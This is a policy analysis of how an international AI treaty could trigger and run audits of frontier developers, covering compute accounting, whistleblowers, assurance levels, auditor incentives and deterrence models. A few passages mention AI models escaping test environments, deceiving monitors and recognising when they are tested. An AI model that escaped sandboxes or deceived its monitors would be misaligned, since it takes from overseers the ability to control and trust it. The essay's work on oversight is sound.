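For AI, the significant quantity could be a tenth of the compute limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, this is 10^25 FLOP, or about 290,000 days of work by a single H100 at 40% utilisation. The 50-day run in the earlier example uses a million chip-days, so 29% of its chip time could be unexplained before an audit began. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the trigger would be 2,900 chip-days, or 0.3% of the same run. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across all of a state's sites. Otherwise, the state could stay just below the trigger at each one.

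The time available to detect a violation also depends on the compute limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s takes about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24. Checks every three months could work for the higher limit but would be far too slow for the lower one.

A party can also hide a mismatch by supplying less data. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor accepts a reported figure if it differs from the truth by no more than the statistical error for that sample size. For a reported rate of 35%, their formula permits an error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 records and 9 points with 100, so the auditor would notice a 5-point exaggeration in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. They suggest flagging any report based on fewer than 500 records. In a treaty, missing or unusually sparse data should also count as a mismatch. Brundage and colleagues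 go further and would have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Finding a mismatch doesn't guarantee an inspection. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements in North Korea didn't match the country's declaration of how much plutonium it had produced. This mismatch, along with intelligence from member states, led the agency to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the agency had no means of forcing its way in. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

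### Staff reports and signs of pressure

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about development practices, which chip monitoring can't cover. At OpenAI, two employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's models broke out of their test environment. Under a treaty that let staff trigger audits, they could have sent the same warning to an outside body with the power to start one.

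The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as their families. It would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against them, set up anonymous reporting channels and oblige the parties to offer asylum. Like Brundage and colleagues, Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but they warn that a state may see this as bribing its citizens to defect.

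The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18% when 10 people know and 87% when 100 do. Real employees influence each other, so these numbers only illustrate why a cheat would keep the group small. To limit malicious reports, the treaty could require each report to include a specific claim that auditors can check, such as that someone cancelled a named test on a given date.

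A treaty could also let signs of commercial or strategic pressure trigger an audit, even if nobody has complained. External signs, such as a rival's launch or a demanding profit forecast, are easy to observe but are weak evidence of skipped safety work. In the study of workplace injuries, companies that only just met their forecasts had about 12% more injuries than others. Suppose the same ratio held for skipped tests, and 2% of ordinary projects skipped one. The rate among projects under pressure would be 2.24%, so 1,000 audits of those projects would find about 22 cases, compared with 20 in the same number of ordinary projects.

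Internal signs are more useful. A waived step can justify an audit without statistical evidence, because the waiver is itself the decision that the audit should examine. A shortened test period is weaker evidence, since better software can make tests faster, but still a reason to ask questions. OpenAI's testers had six months for GPT-4 and less than a week for o3. A rule that flagged any test period less than half as long as the previous comparable model's would have caught this. Auditors could then have checked the company's claim that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

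Developers could get around such a rule by planning short tests from the start, or by recording a waived step as "not applicable". A treaty could make this harder by requiring them to file a test plan before training and having it compared with the plan for the previous model. A developer with faster tests could ask auditors to approve a shorter testing period. The trigger should lead to a quick review of documents before any full audit, because going straight to a full audit would discourage developers from recording waivers.

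### Challenges by another state

Most triggers depend on declarations, so they can't expose an undeclared site. Foreign intelligence services may discover one, and challenge inspections let states act on such intelligence.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member demanded one in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997. A state that demands an inspection loses credibility if it finds nothing. It may also reveal how it got its information, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. The clause may still have deterred some cheating, but we can't tell from its record whether it did.

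Scher and colleagues model their clause on this one but make a challenge much harder to start. A challenge would need credible information and the consensus of the governing council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The draft also lets both countries gather intelligence on each other, which might reveal a breach but wouldn't give inspectors access to the site.

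Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The operator could not move thousands of chips past a search in a day, but it could delete records, so inspectors would have to rely on hashes it had filed earlier. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

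A stronger clause could make the treaty harder to agree on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

### How many audits would find a breach?

Suppose a treaty covers 200 declared training runs a year, of which 4 are in breach. A trigger flags 3 of these 4 and 10% of the other 196, which is about 20 runs. The result is about 23 audits, of which 13% find a breach, assuming that auditors always recognise one. (All the numbers here are invented.)

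A flagged run is more than six times as likely to be in breach as one picked at random, because only 2% of all runs are in breach. Politicians and companies might still conclude that the trigger is useless, since 87% of audits would find nothing. The share that find a breach would fall further if the treaty worked well. With only one breach a year, the same trigger would cause about 21 audits, and fewer than 4% would find anything.

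A stricter trigger, which requires stronger evidence, produces fewer false alarms. Suppose it flags only 2% of the innocent runs, but also only 2 of the 4 breaches. The table shows the results for both triggers, with and without a random sample of 5% of the unflagged runs.

| Rule | Audits a year | Breaches found | Share of audits that find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 22.6 | 3 | 13% |
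| Original trigger and random sample | 31.5 | 3.05 | 10% |
| Stricter trigger | 5.9 | 2 | 34% |
| Stricter trigger and random sample | 15.6 | 2.1 | 13% |

The stricter trigger avoids about 17 audits but misses one more breach. Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm a breach could do. The 17 audits are worth doing if the missed run could produce a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but not if the breach is just a form filed late.

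With the original trigger, the random sample adds about 9 audits a year and finds one extra breach every 20 years on average. It is mainly useful against developers who have learned to avoid the trigger and could otherwise break the rules indefinitely. The sample gives each forbidden run a 5% chance of an audit, so after 14 such runs the chance of at least one audit is 51%.

The random sample also tests whether the trigger misses breaches, though slowly. Ten years of random audits would produce about 89 results. Even if none found a breach, up to 3.3% of the unflagged runs, or about six a year, could statistically still be in breach.

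Asking questions first is a better way for inspectors to cut false alarms than using a stricter trigger. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. Suppose that, with the original trigger, explanations cleared 80% of the compliant runs and none of the runs in breach. About 7 full audits would remain, and 43% of them would find a breach. If inspectors wrongly accepted the explanation for one run in breach, the result would be the same as with the stricter trigger. Inspectors should therefore check each explanation against records.

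Brundage and colleagues describe a similar filter, in which technically skilled regulators could quickly exempt a company that had crossed an audit threshold for a harmless reason. Such filters save work, but they also let the people who run them suppress an audit, so every exemption should come with written reasons that other parties can read.

### A model trigger clause

The clause below assumes a limit of 10^26 FLOP and an inspectorate that works for all the parties. Its numbers are illustrative, and negotiators would have to adjust them as algorithms improve.

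| Provision | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Threshold.** A developer declares any run above 2 × 10^25 FLOP before it starts, counting earlier training of the same model, and files a test plan. The inspectorate audits the model during training and before anyone uses it, including the developer's staff. | A developer would have to understate a run fivefold to exceed the limit without an audit. A rule that applied only at release would miss internal use. |
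| **Fixed date.** Every developer that has crossed the threshold undergoes a security and governance audit once a year. | These change slowly, and a yearly date is hard to evade. |
| **Change.** A new audit is due when a model has gained 5 points on the agreed capability score since its last audit, received 10% more training compute, or gained a new kind of tool or access. | Measuring from the last audit stops small updates from adding up unnoticed. Three measures cover gains that any one of them would miss. |
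| **Incident.** Theft of weights, an escape from a sandbox or deception of the developer's monitors leads to an audit within 14 days. If the developer reports it within three days, the audit covers only that incident at first. | A fixed list leaves less to the developer's judgment, and the narrower audit rewards prompt reports. |
| **Mismatch.** If a state can't account for 10^25 FLOP across its sites, or withholds agreed data, it has five days to explain. An audit follows unless records support the explanation. | The total prevents a state from spreading a breach over many sites. The five days remove many false alarms. |
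| **Waived step.** The developer reports any waived test, and any test period less than half as long as the last comparable one, within two days. The inspectorate reviews the reasons and can order a full audit. | The review happens while the release can still wait. Starting with documents gives developers less reason to hide a waiver. |
| **Staff report.** A specific claim that auditors can check starts an inquiry, and the inspectorate keeps the source secret. | Staff may be the only witnesses to a skipped test. |
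| **Random selection.** A joint secret draw selects 5% of the declared runs that no other trigger has flagged. | No declared run is ever certain to escape an audit. |
| **Challenge.** A state can demand an inspection of any site, with access within 24 hours. Only a three-quarters vote of the other parties can stop it. | Undeclared sites set off few other triggers. The accused state can't veto the inspection. |
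| **Control.** The inspectorate opens every required audit without asking a government. It gives all parties written reasons if it closes one early. If a serious question is still open at the end, the run or the use of the model stays paused. | Political pressure has less chance to prevent an audit, and a deadline can't turn doubt into approval. Some safe models will wait longer as a result. |

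## What should the audit examine, and who should carry it out?

Testing the model is the obvious first step in an audit, but the result describes only the model on the day of the test. Suppose a developer skips testing whether its model can help with biological weapons and lets its staff use the model for two months before release. If auditors then test the model and find nothing dangerous, the developer was lucky rather than careful, and it could skip the same test on its next, more capable model.

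A clean result is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that such tests can't certify a system as safe. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company:

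- Auditors test the public model while the company's staff use a riskier one.
- The company later changes how the model runs, for instance by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat still helps with them when it works as an agent over many steps.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the weights or training systems exposed. Thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

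They would therefore have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### Records that reveal a skipped step

Auditors looking for skipped safety steps need the records the developer made while preparing the model. Each record is more useful when auditors can compare it with another.

| Record | What it can reveal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
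| Test schedules and logs | A test that ended early or never ran | Compare the original plan with the times of the computing jobs |
| Waivers | Who dropped a step, when and why | Look for planned tests that have neither a result nor a waiver |
| Release decisions | Approval before the results were ready | Compare the approval date with the date of the last result |
| Compute accounts | Undeclared models or training runs | Compare the recorded jobs with the chips' total running time |
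| Incident reports | Warnings that managers had before they approved a release | Compare the reports with alerts from the monitoring system |
| Staff interviews | Pressure to finish early, and habits that differ from the written rules | Interview testers separately from their managers |

A manager can easily backdate one document, but it is harder to change a test log, a computing record and several testers' memories so that they all agree. The developer's job log is especially useful because outside monitoring of the chips can't show whether a test ran.

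### Four levels of assurance

What auditors can conclude depends on how much they see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What auditors can conclude | What they may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of questioning several versions of a model, with selected documents and interviews | They found no glaring problem in one system | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
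| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company | The company ran the tests they examined and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and safety-related messages, and continuous monitoring | The company has no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
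| AAL-4, very high | Permanent access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to expose deliberate fraud.

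Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, AAL-2 for the leading ones. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon.

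One obstacle to the top two levels is that auditors have to show that they have seen everything important. This is hard because an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Auditors would also have to keep checking, since any such change could make their findings obsolete.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information auditors most need is often what a company or state most wants to protect. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that lets outsiders test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, still need too much computing to be practical for these audits.

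These obstacles matter more for a treaty than for a national law. A state that expects its rival to cheat has little use for an audit that assumes honesty, and Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-4 may be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China. Until the technology is ready, a treaty could rely more on human auditors working permanently inside a company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Auditors who spend years alongside the same staff may become reluctant to criticise them, however. A treaty could also use several vetted teams, each of which sees only part of the secret material.

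### One shortened test, two audits

Suppose a developer plans to spend 30 days testing whether a new model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, with six specialists working through 60 tasks. When a rival announces a launch, managers stop the test after nine days and 18 tasks. Nobody records a waiver. The safety report says that the test found no dangerous ability, which is true of the 18 completed tasks.

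In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors have three weeks. They ask the model their own biology questions, read the safety report and interview the head of testing about who makes decisions. The developer gives them a signed statement that it followed its procedures. They report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability. This may well be right, but they haven't discovered that the developer completed only 30% of its test.

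In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors also get the test plan, the logs and the release checklist, and they interview the specialists. The plan lists 60 tasks and the logs contain only 18, but the checklist marks the test as complete. Two specialists say that a manager moved them to another project. The auditors repeat six of the 18 tasks and get the same results. They conclude that the developer reported those results honestly but broke its own release rule. They still don't know whether the model is dangerous. To find out, someone would have to do the other 42 tasks, which would take three weeks at the planned pace.

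Even an AAL-2 audit could miss the shortened test. If the developer had planned 20 tests and the auditors examined the logs of five chosen at random, they would have only a 25% chance of picking it. It would be better to first compare the number of planned and completed tasks for all 20 tests, which takes little time, and then examine a few tests closely. If a shortened test period had triggered the audit, the auditors would already know which records to examine. But if managers had invented logs for the missing tasks and persuaded the specialists to vouch for them, AAL-2 auditors would probably accept the logs as real.

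### Private firms, national institutes or an international inspectorate

| | Private auditors | National AI safety institutes | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can pay for specialists, though many cover only one kind of risk | Have capable testers but struggle to match company salaries | Would recruit from the same small pool |
| Secrecy | Promise confidentiality by contract, and may lack security clearance | Can handle classified material, but may not share it with rival states | Would face fears of leaks between rivals, and laws that keep secrets from foreigners |
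| Independence | Often need developers' money and goodwill | Don't need developers' fees, but may favour their own country's companies | Would depend on no single company or state, though members would control its budget |
| Capacity | Small, but can grow if demand grows | Small, and limited by public budgets | Would start from nothing |

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because companies can hire experts and adapt faster than most governments. They also don't want governments to do all the auditing, because governments already make and enforce the rules. They propose a body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials, much like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

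Government testers can be effective too. The British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But their supervision could fail if they came to depend on the companies' expertise, as happened in aviation. The American regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, an aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

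A foreign government has little reason to trust either a rival's national institute or a private firm that the rival licenses. An international inspectorate could choose and lead each audit team and hire private specialists for the technical work. The host country's institute could handle material that foreigners may not see, but a breach would be easiest to hide in that material. The inspectorate could therefore let foreign inspectors ask only narrow questions about it, such as whether a log exists for each planned test.

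### A few hundred testers with borrowed access

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. If 300 of them worked only on audits, in teams of ten, and each audit took four months, they could complete 90 a year. The invented treaty with 200 declared runs needed about 31 audits a year, including the random sample, or about a third of that capacity.

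The real shortage would be worse because many testers specialise, so few could examine a whole company alone. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Testers are also concentrated in a few countries. All the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which works on shared standards, are in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before their release.

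Most evaluators have just days or weeks before a launch, and can only send the model questions and read its answers. The developer may update the model partway through testing, which makes the earlier results obsolete, or switch to a weaker version without warning when its servers are busy.

Chan blames these limits on access being voluntary. A treaty could fix this with a right of access, but good tests would remain expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and testers would be bidding against buyers that include the Russian and North Korean governments.

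### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors can also face commercial pressure. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A harsh audit could therefore have cost Andersen about $52 million in fees.

A field experiment in India shows how much such incentives can matter. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their emissions every year. Factories in the experiment's control group paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

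Working with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. They took all 473 factories in two regions that were subject to these audits and randomly placed about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900).
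- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%.

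Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from more honest auditors taking part. Factories under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't assigned at random.

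### Vehicle testers in New York

More competition between auditors doesn't solve the problem if the customer chooses among them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2007–2010 at 11,423 private test centres in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so centres couldn't compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Many also repaired cars, so a loyal customer was worth far more than the test fee.

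About 93% of cars passed. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, so about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same centre the next year. New centres, which had few regular customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established centres did.

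This wasn't an experiment, and busy areas differ from quiet ones in many ways, but two comparisons suggest that centres were cheating to keep customers. Competition didn't raise the pass rate at centres that tested only their own organisation's vehicles. And where it did raise the pass rate, it did so mainly for cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to fake.

### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

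Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of AI auditors. The results from New York suggest that a larger pool could produce more lenient audits if developers choose their own auditors, even if the price is fixed. A treaty's inspectorate should therefore assign auditors at random from those with the right skills.

The auditors' payment should also come from a common fund. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to its independence. An AI auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are too few frontier developers for many auditors to have seven each. A levy on all developers would remove this dependence on individual clients. At $1 million each, 31 audits a year would cost $31 million, or $37 million if a second team repeated a fifth of the work. That is about five hours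 of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the number of qualified people limits audits more than money does.

The comparison with pollution audits is weakest where auditors have to use judgment. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but honest auditors may disagree about how dangerous a model is. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to give the answer they expected a second team to give. A treaty could instead tie pay to agreement on facts the second team can check, such as how many planned tasks the developer completed and when managers approved the release. Skipped safety steps are easier to audit this way than overall risk.

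Random assignment also works less well in a small field. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year, all doing similar work, but only one or two AI organisations may be able to judge a particular biological test. Many AI experts also own shares in frontier developers or may hope to work for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Because experts are scarce, they would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs on a team led by someone else.

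Car owners usually just want their car to pass inspection, but an AI developer may want to know about faults that would annoy its customers. Its auditors may therefore face less pressure to overlook ordinary product failures than to overlook rare dangers to outsiders or a skipped test that could delay a launch.

Neither study involved a government that wanted its own auditors to be lenient. If a treaty chose auditors by lot but only from the country under audit, that country's government could still pressure them. Each team should therefore include members from several countries, and the second team, which repeats part of the work, should have a leader from a different country than the first team's leader.

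## How likely must detection be, and how heavy the consequences, to deter a breach?

Even an accurate audit deters a breach only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. The chance of detection must therefore exceed the gain divided by the penalty. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection isn't enough.

### What a three-week head start is worth

Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week at the third-quarter rate that Financial Express reports. If a company of this size released a model three weeks early by skipping a test, and the new model raised its revenue by 10% during those weeks, it would take in about $390 million more.

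The extra profit would be smaller than the extra revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which would put the extra profit at about $59 million. But if the new model runs on chips the company already pays for, most of the extra revenue would be profit. The table therefore uses $59 million, the full extra revenue, and a middle figure of $200 million.

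| Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed if the gain is $59 million | $200 million | $390 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low |
| New York and Illinois: $3 million for a repeated violation | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low |
| EU, based on 2025 revenue: about $150 million | 39% | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low |
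| EU, based on 2026 revenue: about $1.5 billion | 4% | 13% | 26% |

The two EU rows differ because the 3% cap applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The faster a company is growing, the further this cap lags behind the gain from a breach. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump* relays a report that Anthropic expected roughly $5 billion in revenue for 2025. Its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. If the preceding year means the year before the decision, the maximum would be less than one day of Anthropic's current revenue for a fine imposed in 2026, and about eight days for one imposed in 2027.

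Actual fines may be well below these maximums. In California the amount depends on the severity of the violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Even at the maximum fine, a Californian prosecutor would have to count 200 separate violations for the fines to match a $200 million gain. The European Commission must show intent or negligence and weigh the gravity and duration of the breach.

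Lawmakers have considered heavier fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which would still have been too little here. An earlier, stricter Californian bill capped the fine at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, 30% is $300 million, which would deter a $200 million gain if detection were at least 67% likely.

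The calculation leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and staff who resign in protest, so some companies will comply even when the fine alone is too small to deter them. But a treaty that relied on these other deterrents would have the least effect on companies that worry little about them.

### Fines, delays and chips

If auditors catch 30% of skipped tests and the gain is $200 million, the consequence has to cost the company at least $667 million to deter a breach. Several kinds of consequence could cost that much.

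| Consequence | Size needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $667 million | It becomes trivial as companies grow. |
| Share of revenue | 1% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate | It has no effect on an army or a laboratory that sells nothing. |
| Forced delay | 10 weeks | It comes too late if others have already copied or misused the model. |
| Loss of chips | 4% of the company's computing for three months | It also hurts customers and safety research. |

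A forced delay is the easiest penalty to set, because regulators don't need to know what a head start is worth. If each week is worth v, a company gains 3v by releasing three weeks early and loses 10v from a ten-week delay. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss equals the gain, whatever the value of v. This assumes that every week of delay is equally harmful to the company. If rivals would overtake it during a ten-week delay, a shorter one would be enough. The delay would also have to cover use by the company's own staff, who could otherwise spend the ten weeks using the model to build the next one.

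The figure for chips assumes that revenue falls in proportion to computing power. That is plausible for Anthropic, which told investors that customers want more than its computing power can supply. Unlike a fine, losing chips also slows the work that caused the concern. A state that makes its own chips would have less to fear from such a penalty than one that imports them.

A treaty also needs a separate penalty for obstruction. Under the EU rule, refusing to provide documents or access to a model carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules. If a company already expects the maximum fine for a breach, it may have little to lose by hiding the evidence.

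### Auditing past offenders more often

Inspectors who can't raise fines or hire more staff can still choose whom to inspect. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed that this choice can make companies comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on students with a game that has two inspection groups:

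- In the lenient group, inspectors check a company in 20% of rounds. A violation costs 50 and moves the company to the strict group.
- In the strict group, inspectors check it in 50% of rounds, and a violation costs 300. A company that passes an inspection may return to the lenient group.

In one version, complying cost 200 a round, and a company that passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of returning. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing.

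In the strict group, violating costs less than complying in a single round, because the expected fine is 0.5 × 300 = 150, but complying costs less over the whole game. A company that keeps violating stays in the strict group and pays 150 a round until the game ends, or 1,500 on average. If it complies there instead, it can expect to leave after about two rounds, and even if it then violates whenever it is in the lenient group, its expected cost from the same starting point is only 877. This result depends on the chance of returning to the lenient group. When that chance is 10% instead of 90%, the strategy costs 1,737, and the company does better by violating.

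A company that follows the cheaper strategy spends about 31% of its time in the strict group, and inspectors check it in 29% of rounds on average. If they spread the same number of inspections evenly and always charged the higher fine, the expected fine would be 88 and the company would never comply. Targeting past offenders raises compliance from zero to 31% without extra inspections.

The 114 students responded less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. They complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one, compared with predictions of 100% and zero. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people usually but not always choose the more profitable option. A penalty that only just exceeds the gain may therefore fail to deter many breaches.

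Evidence from American air pollution rules suggests that treating repeat offenders more severely can have a large benefit outside the laboratory. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that if regulators stopped doing this, pollution damage would rise by 164% if fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage the same. These figures come from a statistical model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, so they depend on that model being right.

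Harrington's scheme has a serious drawback for AI, because companies in the lenient group still break the rules. A regulator can tolerate that for ordinary pollution but not for a training run that could produce a dangerous model. Inspectors could use the scheme for late reports and incomplete test records while still checking every large run frequently.

AI audits can also cover past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe earlier tax experiments in which checking an offender's past returns worked better than checking future ones, since someone who expects future audits can start reporting honestly. They add that past checks are rarely possible with pollution, because nobody can measure last year's emissions. But AI developers can keep test logs and training records, so one proven breach could trigger an audit of several years of records.

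The strict group should have an exit for innocent companies too. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes record violations by mistake, a permanent group for habitual offenders will eventually contain every company. Monitors that raise many false alarms would fill the group quickly.

### The condition for states

No court can make a major power pay a fine. If one country secretly resumes forbidden work, the main thing the other can do is resume its own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates when the prospect of this response is enough. In the model, two countries agree to pause work that makes AI more capable while they continue safety research. A country's payoff depends on what both do:

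| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | C | 2.5 |
| Both race openly | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | S | 0.6 |

A side that cheats successfully gets 0.7 more than it would by keeping the agreement. If the other side finds out in time and restarts, the cheating side ends up in an open race and gets 2.2 less than if it had succeeded. As with the company, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is the gain divided by the loss, which is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

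To turn this into a rate of inspection, suppose monitoring would uncover an existing breach at random moments, m times a month on average. The response window is w months. The chance that monitoring finds nothing in that time is e^(−m × w), so cheating pays on average

e^(−m × w) × T + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × R

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when C is no smaller than this. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the lowest rate that deters:

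m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. If the window is 12 months, the countries need 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a breach would go undiscovered for 31 months on average.

Such weak monitoring can deter because the model assumes that governments compare average payoffs. A government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it values success more than its rival supposed, still has a 68% chance of getting away with it, so this level of monitoring offers limited protection if deterrence fails.

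Protection would be much more expensive. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. In Gan's example, each country pays 27 per unit of m, so this would cost each of them 5.2. But the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each than an open race (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. The highest rate both would accept is 0.056 findings a month (1.5 / 27). At that rate, a breach at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time.

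### Why the agreement runs out

In the model, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to respond. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because the follower initially makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

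The window for detecting a breach shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. For a model of given ability, four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research, so that pace doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and needs less time to close the same gap, and inspectors have to look harder to keep the chance of detection at 32%.

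| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed a month | Payoff from cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the window falls to 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth.

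Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the rate both sides will pay for, and a window of about 3.4 months is then enough. Cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end on schedule before a new breach could succeed, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the main example, the countries can't support an agreement even at the start.

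Other changes also move the date:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
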